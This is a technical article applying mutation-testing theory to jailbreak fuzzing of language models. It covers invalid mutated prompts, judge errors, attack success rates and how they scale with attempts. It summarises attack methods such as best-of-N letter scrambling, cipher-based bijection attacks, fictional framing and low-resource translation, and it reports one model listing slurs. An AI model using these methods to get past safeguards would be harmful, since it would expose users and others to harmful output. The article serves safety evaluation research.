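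A conventional program also has, at least in principle, a specification that defines correct behavior. A language model has no complete list of the prompts it ought to refuse. Moshood and colleagues used the developers' published safety claims as a substitute. They found 56 claims for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 29 of which could be tested with prompts. The benchmark they chose had suitable prompts for 17. Even then, a refusal is not always the right result to check for. One claim was that the models would occasionally comply with extreme attempts at misuse, so a harmful answer would be consistent with it.

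The exposure score avoids some of this difficulty by using the original model as the standard, but it therefore doesn't count any weakness the original already has. In the table, prompt D is the only prompt that jailbreaks the original, and it adds nothing to the exposure score.

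## How many mutated prompts and recorded successes are valid tests?

Equivalent mutants should not count towards a mutation score, but no general method can find them all.

To see why, suppose a program runs another program, Q, and then prints "yes", while a mutant runs Q and then prints "no". The two differ if Q eventually finishes, but if Q runs forever, neither prints anything and the mutant is equivalent. A method that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The standard reference for the result in mutation testing is *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing* (Budd and Angluin, 1982).

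### How common are equivalent mutants?

In *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, Schuler and Zeller (2012) manually examined 140 mutants that the tests of seven Java programs had failed to detect. Of these, 63 (45%) were equivalent. Classifying one mutant took nearly 15 minutes on average, and the hardest took over two hours.

Equivalent mutants made up only about 7% of all mutants but a much larger share of the undetected ones, because tests can detect only non-equivalent mutants. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman et al., 2024) gives an example in which 5% of mutants are equivalent and the tests detect 80% of all mutants, so equivalent mutants are 25% of the undetected ones. If better tests detect 90%, that share rises to 50%, and with perfect tests every undetected mutant is equivalent.

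Kushigian and colleagues classified 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and estimated the typical share of equivalent mutants at about 3%. The share depends heavily on the operators. For example, one older operator replaces a number with its absolute value, which changes nothing if the number is never negative.

*Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, 2015) proposed a partial remedy that takes little computation. A compiler translates a program into machine code and simplifies it along the way. If a mutant and the original produce identical machine code, they must behave identically, so the tester can safely discard the mutant. The method removed 7.4% of 129,161 mutants of six C programs as equivalent. On a separate set of 990 mutants that people had already classified as equivalent, it identified about 30%.

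It works much less well for Java, where Kushigian and colleagues found that it detected at most 5% of equivalent mutants. People have to judge the rest, and they make mistakes. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment in which testers misclassified about a fifth of 50 mutants.

### How redundant mutants inflate a score

Comparing machine code also showed that 21% of the mutants were duplicates of other mutants. A duplicate is a real fault that some test can detect, but including it means counting the same fault twice.

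In the function `larger` from the start, changing `>` to `<` or to `<=` gives two mutants that both return the smaller number, so they are duplicates. Both are also redundant because any test that kills the `!=` mutant or the `==` mutant kills them too. The test `larger(5, 2)` kills three of the four non-equivalent mutants (75%). Without the duplicate, it kills two of three (67%). If only `!=` and `==` remain, it kills one of two (50%). The test is the same each time, so the higher scores came from the redundant mutants.

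Redundant mutants usually raise the score because they are easier to kill than the mutants that make them redundant. In *Do redundant mutants affect the effectiveness and efficiency of mutation analysis?*, Just, Kapfhammer and Schweiggert (2012) found that they inflated the score by up to 10%. Duplicates of a surviving mutant, however, lower the score. Papadakis and colleagues warn that one testing method can therefore wrongly appear better than another just because it kills more duplicates.

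### The same errors in prompts

A mutated prompt that has lost its harmful request is invalid, and is the closest counterpart of an equivalent mutant. For example, deleting "illegally" from a question about how to buy a gun illegally leaves a question that a model may answer. The answer then looks like a gap in the safeguards, just as a surviving equivalent mutant looks like a gap in the tests.

Near-copies of a prompt resemble duplicate mutants, and a judge that misreads replies is a third source of error. Each error can move the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction:

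| Error | Raises the ASR when | Lowers the ASR when |
|---|---|---|
| The mutated prompt has lost its harmful request | the model answers and the judge counts a success | the model refuses, or the judge sees that the answer is harmless |
| Several mutated prompts are near-copies | the prompt they copy succeeds | the prompt they copy fails |
| The judge misreads the reply | it counts a useless reply or an unusual refusal as a success | it overlooks a harmful answer |

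### 312 apparent failures, 19 confirmed

The best evidence on how often these errors occur comes from an October 2026 study by Moshood and colleagues, whose tool is called LEST. They took 97 seed prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. Sixty-two of the seeds concerned violence and other harmful content, 22 prejudice against social groups, and 13 mental health and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the seeds and GPT-5.5 refused 93.

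The seven operators made modest changes. They replaced words with synonyms, inserted or deleted an adjective or adverb, changed the first person to the third or the third to the first, paraphrased the whole request, or swapped one social group for another. The tool could apply several in a row.

Every new prompt had to pass four automatic checks:

- A language model had to rate it as acceptable English.
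- By another model's measure of how predictable a text is, it could not be more than twice as unnatural as its seed.
- Its meaning had to stay close to the seed's, with a similarity of at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is identical. Prompts that swapped social groups were exempt.
- Its spelling had to differ enough from both its seed and the prompt it came from.

The researchers then raised the similarity threshold to 0.85, removed near-copies and used a classifier to discard prompts that no longer looked harmful. They did not use it on the prompts about prejudice, because it had missed some that were plainly harmful.

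The two models gave 3,672 replies to the remaining 1,836 prompts. In 255 cases the model had already answered the seed, so only the other 3,417 replies could count as new failures. Three automated judges voted on each reply and flagged 312 of those 3,417 (9.1%). Three researchers then read every flagged case and decided whether the prompt still made the harmful request and whether the reply actually fulfilled it.

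| Result of the human check | Replies | Share of the 312 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt had lost its harmful request | 159 | 51.0% |
| The reviewers could not agree on whether it had | 18 | 5.8% |
| The model had not really complied | 94 | 30.1% |
| The reviewers could not settle whether it had | 22 | 7.1% |
| Confirmed failure | 19 | 6.1% |

The 6.1% is the share of flagged replies that were real failures. Confirmed failures make up 0.6% of the 3,417 replies that could count, about a sixteenth of the rate from the automated judges. The failures were not trivial, though. They came from 11 (6.6%) of the 167 testable combinations of a model and a seed. In one case, Claude refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed slurs against another when a mutated prompt asked for them, and did so again in four more runs.

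The automatic checks had worked fairly well on the prompts as a whole. In a sample of 150 mutated prompts, 134 (89%) kept their harmful request, but only 88 of the 312 flagged cases (28%) clearly did. A well-defended model refuses nearly all the valid prompts and answers many of the invalid ones, so invalid prompts make up a larger share of its apparent failures than of the prompts as a whole. Equivalent mutants make up a high share of survivors for the same reason.

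Suppose 100 of 1,000 mutated prompts are invalid, and two models each answer half of those, which the judge counts as successes. The weaker model also answers 20% of the 900 valid prompts, or 180, so its reported ASR is 23%, and 22% of its recorded successes are false. The stronger model answers 1% of the valid prompts, or 9, so its reported ASR is 5.9%, nearly six times its rate on valid prompts, and 85% of its recorded successes are false. As models improve, an ASR computed without checking prompt validity increasingly reflects the quality of the prompts.

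Running the prompts again does not remove these errors, because a model that answers a harmless question once will probably answer it again. Moshood and colleagues sent each flagged prompt four more times, and the judges counted about 80% of the new replies as compliant.

The figure of 19 is uncertain. The reviewers agreed only moderately well, and they read only flagged replies, so the count omits any harmful reply that the judges missed. Even if someone read a random sample of 150 of the other 3,105 replies and found nothing harmful, up to about 60 harmful ones could remain at the 95% confidence level.

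### How the judge changes the result

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the judges' success counts differed most for the translation attack, which translated each of 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translated the replies back into English. Testing this on three small open models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3) gave 150 cases. The keyword judge counted 144 successes (96.0%), a classifier trained on human preferences between answers counted 94 (62.7%), and the language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%).

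The translation attack therefore ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

No judge was consistently the strictest. For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted no successes in 150 cases and the language model counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so they could not measure how often each judge was wrong. The instructions they gave the language model had been checked for accuracy, but with a different model. In a separate test that repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2, one of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated a success rate of about 42%. The language model's estimate was 50%, and keyword matching gave 100%.

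Those scoring instructions came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024 to deal with what they called empty jailbreaks. They found that keyword matching overstated success compared with human ratings. One reason, as Maiorano (2026) summarises their work in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, is that a jailbreak can get past a model's safety training and also make its answers worse. StrongREJECT therefore scores how useful a reply is:

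score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is how specific the reply is and c is how convincing it is, both from 1 to 5. A fairly specific reply (4) that is neither convincing nor unconvincing (3) scores 5/8, or 0.625, which Nguyen and colleagues would count as a success because it exceeds 0.5. A reply with nothing relevant counts as a refusal and scores 0. The method still leans towards finding successes, since the judge must choose the higher rating when in doubt, and a reply can be specific and convincing but wrong.

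Keyword judges also miss refusals that contain none of their keywords. Maiorano sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 attack prompts and paraphrases of them, and a keyword judge found no refusals in the 1,430 replies. By that measure, the model was no safer than a dummy program that repeated every request. A language model judge scored a different set of 125 replies, to prompts that an attacking model had refined, and found refusals in 56% to 100% of them, depending on the type of attack. The two judges scored replies to different prompts, so the gap does not measure the keyword judge's error rate.

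Maiorano's second judge was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model under test. If the model answers a disguised request because it fails to detect the harm, it may also fail to detect the harm when judging the answer.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a similar fault in ordinary software. A test in an air traffic simulator compared the width of an aircraft's holding pattern with an expected width calculated by the simulator's own code. One mutation shrank the pattern by 24%. The test allowed only a 6% difference, but it passed because the mutation also shrank the expected width. When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the test detected 8 more of 46 mutants.

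### Do false successes at least make a test cautious?

A safety team might prefer a judge that counts too many successes because it considers a false alarm less harmful than a missed danger. If the reported success rate is always too high, a model that passes is safer than it appears.

This works only if the judge rarely overlooks real successes. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the effect of both errors:

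reported ASR = h × a + f × (1 − a)

In this formula, a is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and f is the share of failures that it marks as successes. If the true rate is 1%, a judge with h = 90% and f = 5% reports 5.9%, and 85% of its recorded successes are false. If the true rate is 50%, the same judge reports 47.5%. It therefore makes a model look less robust than it is when the true rate is below one third, and more robust when the true rate is above one third.

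The exaggeration also depends on how many replies the judge scores for each goal. With f = 1% and 50 independent replies, a judge would record at least one false success on about 39% of goals even if no attack worked.

False successes also distort comparisons. In the LEST study, the judges flagged 186 replies from GPT-5.5 and 126 from Claude, but the confirmed failures came from 5 of GPT-5.5's seeds and 6 of Claude's. The ranking of operators changes as well:

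| Last operator applied | Replies that could count | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap social group | 591 | 100 (16.9%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Delete adjective or adverb | 226 | 33 (14.6%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Paraphrase | 1,143 | 95 (8.3%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| Insert adjective or adverb | 446 | 32 (7.2%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Replace words with synonyms | 965 | 50 (5.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Change person (both directions) | 46 | 2 (4.3%) | 0 |

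Swapping social groups looks twice as effective as paraphrasing when measured by flagged replies, but it has no lead when measured by confirmed failures. Moshood and colleagues consider 19 confirmed failures too few to rank the operators, but the table shows that the flagged counts cannot rank them either. Two-thirds of the flagged replies (209) concerned prejudice, the subject on which the researchers had skipped the classifier for harmless prompts, and the reviewers confirmed only 5 of those 209. A team that focused on the operator with the most flagged replies would mostly be studying invalid prompts.

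The judges in the LEST study could not affect which prompts the tool tried. Most jailbreak fuzzers, however, create new prompts from recorded successes, so a judge's mistakes also affect what they try next. Suppose half of a tool's prompts get a harmful answer 2% of the time, and the other half get only useless replies, 10% of which the judge counts as successes. If new prompts perform like their parents, the prompts that get only useless replies make up 83% of the next generation and 96% of the one after. Over those two generations, the reported ASR rises from 6% to 9.7% while the real rate falls from 1% to less than 0.1%.

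Nguyen and colleagues warn that a search can overfit to its judge in this way, and they recommend a separate judge for the final evaluation where possible. They did not measure how often such overfitting happens. In one of their eight attacks, PAIR, the language model that guided the search also scored the final results. By that model's scoring, PAIR succeeded in 31 of 150 cases, below the average for the eight attacks, so sharing a judge gave it no obvious advantage.

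Rechecking the results with a separate judge can remove false successes, but it can't change which prompts the tool already sent. TurboFuzzLLM, for example, drops each harmful question as soon as its own judge records a success. If every prompt has a 1% chance of a real success and a 4% chance of a false one, the first recorded success is false four times out of five. The tool then moves on, even if a few more prompts would have exposed a real weakness.

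## What does an attack success rate estimate, and what does it say about attacks never tried?

If every mutated prompt in a campaign is valid and the judge makes no mistakes, the attack success rate (ASR) is an accurate record of what happened. But testers usually use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better, and such claims also cover prompts that nobody has sent.

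Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial. In such a trial, 65% of patients on a new drug might be alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old drug. These figures describe only the patients in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat the figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on the other would mean estimating two different things, and adding more patients would not fix that.

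### What fixes the quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that three things determine what an attack success rate (ASR) estimates: the success criteria (which replies count as harmful), the distribution of goals (which harmful requests matter, and how much) and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if the quantities they estimate are comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each campaign measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

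They found that a comparison Huang and colleagues published in 2023 was not coherent. One attack, which changes the settings a model uses to choose its words, had an attack success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2. Another, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, had a rate of 31%. But the first attack generated 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second generated one reply per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the figures do not show which attack is better.

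Problems with the goals, as well as the judge, can make an ASR invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of them about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for one of the ten, was borderline for seven, and was plainly acceptable for two. A high ASR on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

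For a mutation-based campaign, the conditions include the generator, the tool that writes the prompts. Suppose its prompts fall into m kinds, such as rewordings and role-play. If wᵢ is the share of prompts of kind i, and pᵢ is the average chance that a prompt of that kind succeeds, then the rate per attack estimates

expected ASR = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

The model and the generator together determine each p, but the generator alone determines the weights. If 80% of the prompts are rewordings that succeed 1% of the time, and 20% are role-play prompts that succeed 10% of the time, the expected ASR is 2.8%. Reversing the proportions raises it to 8.2% for the same model. If the generator never translates a prompt, translation has a weight of zero, and the expected ASR is the same whether translated prompts would always fail or always succeed.

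### How the number of tries changes the rate

If each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries, although each try is no more likely to succeed. A rate per goal therefore means little without the number of tries.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna by changing their budgets. An attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, while one that wraps requests in fiction succeeded on 32% with only one reply per goal. When both could draw up to five replies, the fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The number of replies may not explain the whole change, because the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one.

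The formula applies to one goal at a time, and the chance of success per try varies between goals. Two models could each comply with 1% of all prompts. If every goal has the same 1% chance for the first model, 90 tries per goal will succeed on about 60% of the goals. If 2% of the goals have a 50% chance for the second model and the rest have none, 90 tries per goal will succeed on only 2% of all goals.

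Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With one reply per request, the ASR on Llama 2 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. With 49 replies, it rose with the temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. At a high temperature, simply sending each of the 160 requests 50 times gave an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this repetition as a baseline that any new attack should beat.

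The tries must also be able to produce different results. If a tool encodes a request in a fixed way and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, 100 tries provide no more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends reporting, for each goal, the number of distinct responses divided by the number of tries. In its main tests, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

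### Forecasting success at larger budgets

Attackers can often make more attempts than testers, so several researchers have tried to predict the ASR for numbers of attempts they did not test. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) took 159 harmful requests and randomly altered each one up to 10,000 times by scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding stray characters. It stopped altering a request once a version succeeded, and people checked the apparent successes.

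These crude alterations succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. Randomness in the replies explains only part of this increase. With 500 tries, altering the requests succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many goals as repeating them unchanged, depending on the model. A prompt that had succeeded once succeeded again only about 20% of the time.

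Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR roughly followed a power law in the number of tries N:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

For example, if a = 3 and b = 0.3, the ASR is 5% after one try, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. They fitted a and b to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

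Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the differences between goals. They assumed that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken then falls in a regular way:

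share unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)ᵅ

If 20% of goals are unbroken after 100 tries and the fitted curve's exponent α is 0.4, about 8% should be unbroken after 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries were off by 1.7 points on average. A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries, was off by 12.0 points. It treats any goal without a success in 100 tries as unbreakable.

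Feng and colleagues also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters did worse than a model trained to write jailbreak text when each had one try. By the 15th try, the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 tries their ASR was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

The power law itself is now in doubt. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested 400 harmful requests with up to 10,000 alterations each and found that the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. The share of unbroken requests therefore falls faster and faster, so a fixed exponent fitted to a small campaign will understate the danger of a large one. This could explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models.

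Biroli's formula, which lets the exponent vary, predicted from the first 100 tries what share of requests would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues on the same two small models. Even a better formula eventually has too little data, because once almost every request in a test set has been broken, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one.

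Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked instead how effective the best prompt in a large collection will be. They estimated each prompt's chance of drawing a harmful reply, even when it was tiny, and studied how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts. If only one prompt in n has a chance of at least Q(n), they expect −log Q(n) to fall as a power of n.

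Suppose the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The logarithm of the success rate has shrunk by a third in magnitude. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 should work about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no success.

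Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict how well the best of 90,000 would work, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that both sets of prompts came from the same source and that attackers do not adjust their prompts to the model's replies. Biroli's formula also excludes attacks that revise a prompt after each refusal. These forecasts all concern running the same generator for longer.

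### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings that a tester must choose, and a study often reports only the best combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), a test of many combinations on 100 harmful goals, the best one missed many goals that others broke. The study proposes two measures to report alongside the ASR:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

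union coverage = goals broken by at least one configuration / all goals

A variant sensitivity of 0 means all the configurations do equally well, and a value near 1 means the best one does far better than a typical one. One of the two attacks was PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt after each failure. Maple and colleagues ran it with three sets of instructions for that second model and with one, two or three rounds of revision. The other, bijection learning, teaches the target a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. Its 36 configurations varied the number of examples and the number of letters the cipher left unchanged.

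| Attack and target | Configurations | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union coverage | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

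The best configuration's attack success rate (ASR) was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the union's. On all three targets, the best bijection configuration left all 26 letters unchanged, so it did not disguise the request. Someone who saw only the best ASR could easily attribute it to the cipher.

Part of the gap comes from the number of tries, since the union of 36 configurations gives each goal 36 chances and the best configuration gives it one. Maple and colleagues did not run the best configuration 36 times for comparison. On Llama, repeating it might have added nothing if it succeeded on the same 17 goals every time. If it had a 17% chance of succeeding on any goal in each run, 36 runs would have produced a success on nearly all of them.

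Some evidence suggests that the configurations broke different goals. On Llama, the six that left every letter unchanged together broke 31 goals. Another six, which left 18 letters unchanged, each had an ASR of at most 8%, yet they broke 12 goals that the first six had missed. A tester who kept only the strongest setting would have missed those 12. Union coverage still counts only goals broken by configurations that someone ran, and adding configurations can raise it but never lower it.

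### When nothing succeeds

Now suppose that a campaign ends without a single success. If the true chance of success per prompt is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 refusals, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million refusals.

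A limit of 1% still allows p to be 1%, and an attacker who ran the same generator another 300 times would then have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The limit also applies to the average over all the goals. If the 300 tries cover 100 goals with three tries each, the three refusals for any one goal, chosen in advance, rule out only a chance of success above 63%.

Near-copies weaken the result further. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 variants of each of 10 templates, and variants of the same template always succeed or fail together. The tester has then effectively tried only 10 attacks. If the templates are a random sample from a larger collection and all 10 fail, the tester can conclude at most that fewer than about 26% of the templates in that collection would work.

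### How much is still undiscovered?

Most campaigns have some successes, and the pattern among them gives a clue about what is missing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compared a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches a limited number of insects in a rainforest and has to estimate how many species are still undiscovered. If the ecologist has seen many species only once, that suggests there are many more to find.

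Böhme used an estimator that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next observation belongs to a new species ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

In Böhme's main example, each input to a program is an observation, and its species is the path it takes through the code together with whether it causes a crash. The first input to cause a crash would therefore belong to a new species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash, which Böhme calls the residual risk.

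He ran the fuzzer AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 447 paths exactly once, so the residual risk was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had found only 95 paths exactly once, and the risk was about 0.8 in a million. It found no crashes in a week of fuzzing.

A tester can sort successful jailbreaks by technique, using an agreed list. Suppose a campaign of 4,000 prompts has 200 successes: 120 by role-play, 60 by fictional settings, 17 by ciphers and one each by three other techniques. Three techniques appear only once, so the chance that the next success uses a new technique is about 3/200, or 1.5%. The chance that the next prompt both succeeds and uses a new technique is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%.

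The estimate depends on how the tester separates techniques on the list. If the tester decides that the three rare techniques are one, that technique has three successes, no technique appears exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero. Prompts that combine techniques also complicate the count, because a prompt that uses three new techniques is one discovery but adds three entries to the list.

*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses the same problem in software, where one input can reach several new pieces of code at once. The chance that the next input reveals a bug is at most the chance that it reaches new code, which is at most the expected number of new pieces it reaches. When one input can belong to several species, Good–Turing estimates that expected number, so it can greatly overstate the risk.

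*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a mutant the tests kill can also count as a species. The weakened copies of a language model described earlier could count as species too. If many copies are each exposed by exactly one prompt, running the generator for longer would probably expose more copies.

Estimating the total number of species is harder than estimating the chance of finding a new one. Böhme used the Chao1 formula, which adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. For the image library, the estimated total was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24. The 24-hour estimate implied that just over 100 paths were still missing, but AFL found nearly 300 more by the end of the week, for a total of 5,392.

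Running a campaign for longer also brings diminishing returns. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time may require doubling the number of machines. They based this on over four years of processor time and almost 300 programs.

This is because the common bugs turn up first. Suppose a jailbreak generator succeeds with one technique once in every 100 prompts, with a second once in every 1,000, and with a third once in every 10,000. Finding each new technique then takes about ten times as many prompts as finding the one before. A tester who adds an operator for the third technique could find it within a few dozen prompts.

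### Outside the generator

Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its seeds and mutation operators. The same limit applies to the rule of three and to any Good–Turing estimate for jailbreaks. Both assume that the prompts tried are a random sample, and their results apply only to the source of that sample. They don't cover prompts that an attacker writes in another way, because those come from a different source.

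A narrow generator can even look better than a broad one. Suppose a tool has four operators, each corresponding to one technique, and each succeeds 50 times. No technique appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero. That is correct for this tool, which has no fifth technique to find, but a fifth technique could still succeed against the model every time. A broader tool with a few techniques that succeeded only once would get a higher estimate of undiscovered risk, although it had tested the model more thoroughly.

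The estimate therefore helps a tester decide when to stop running a particular tool. If it is near zero, more queries will probably repeat known results, and the remaining budget is better used on different seeds or operators.

### When the search learns from its results

Even for a single generator, the bounds assume that the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Most jailbreak fuzzers break this assumption because they build new prompts from those that worked. Software fuzzers also break it when they keep inputs that reach new code. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues call the resulting error adaptive bias, and Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that it prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach.

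*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) is mainly about adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises during a campaign as the fuzzer collects inputs that bring it closer to the error, and estimates that ignore this can be far too optimistic. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk looks acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz developed new estimators that account for this bias.

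A jailbreak tool can have the same problem before its first success. Suppose it ranks refused prompts by how close they came to succeeding and alters the best of them, as TriageFuzz does. If each of its first 300 prompts has a 0.1% chance of success, all 300 will fail about 74% of the time. If the search has by then found refused prompts whose altered versions each have a 5% chance, the rule of three's upper limit of 1% is too low for the prompts it tries next.

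Learning from successes can also hide techniques that the tool has barely explored. Suppose a tool has 20 successes, and four techniques appear only once each, so the Good–Turing estimate is 4/20, or 20%. The tool then concentrates on its most successful template and records 380 more successes, all with the same technique. The estimate falls to 4/400, or 1%, although the tester has learned nothing about the rarer techniques. If the tool went back to choosing prompts as it did at the start, the chance that its next success would use a new technique would still be about 20%.

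A tester can avoid most of this by separating the search from the measurement. After the search, the tester stops the tool from learning, fixes its templates and operator probabilities, and draws a new random sample of prompts. The bounds then apply to the tool in its final state. If 300 new prompts all fail, the tool in that state succeeds less than about 1% of the time. An attacker who restarts the search and lets the tool learn from each reply could still do better.

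## Does resisting single mutations imply resisting their combinations?

Testers can try each operator alone with few prompts, but combinations soon become too numerous to test. Twelve operators give 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered sequences of three, even if no operator repeats. Testers could skip these combinations if a model that refuses every prompt with one alteration also refused prompts with several. Software testers make a similar assumption, called the coupling effect, whenever they use only mutants with a single change.

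### Two versions of the coupling effect

Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, explain that the software researcher Jeff Offutt split the original idea into two hypotheses:

- The coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests which detect all simple faults in a program also detect a high percentage of its complex faults.
- The mutation coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests which kill all mutants with one change also kill a large percentage of mutants with several changes.

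The mutation version compares artificial faults only with other artificial faults, so it could be true even if mutants did not resemble programmers' real mistakes. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) reports that earlier research had confirmed the mutation version but not the general one.

The reachable set R(S, O, k) contains the prompts that can be produced by chaining at most k operators. The corresponding question for prompts is whether a model that refuses every valid prompt in R(S, O, 1) also refuses nearly all of R(S, O, 2) and R(S, O, 3).

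### Experiments on small programs

Lipton and Sayward ran an early experiment on a short program called FIND. The tests they had built for single-change mutants were also adequate for samples of mutants with two, three and four changes. Offutt's experiment, published in 1992, added two small programs, MID and TRITYP, and used every mutant with two changes. Jia and Harman report that tests designed to kill single-change mutants also killed over 99% of those with two or three changes.

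Bybro (2003), in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs*, reports that one of Offutt's programs, which classifies triangles, had 951 mutants with one change and 350,982 with two. The tests built for the single-change mutants missed only ten of the two-change mutants, or about one in 35,000. Bybro adds that this does not prove the general hypothesis, because nobody knew whether mutants with several changes accurately modeled complex faults.

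Random or exhaustive combinations might still miss the few that a targeted search would find. *Search-Based Generation of Undetected Quantum Circuit Mutants* (2026) searched for changes to quantum programs that tests would not detect. It found slightly fewer undetected mutants with two changes than with one, although the two kinds behaved similarly overall.

### Why combined faults rarely escape

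If a test detects each of two faults separately, it can miss the combination only when the faults mask each other. Suppose a shop's program calculates a bill like this:

```
total = price + fee - discount
```

One mutant changes the plus to a minus, and another changes the minus to a plus. The table shows the totals for a price of 100.

| Version | Fee 5, discount 5 | Fee 5, discount 3 |
|---|---|---|
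| Original | 100 | 102 |
| Plus becomes minus | 90 | 92 |
| Minus becomes plus | 110 | 108 |
| Both changes | 100 | 98 |

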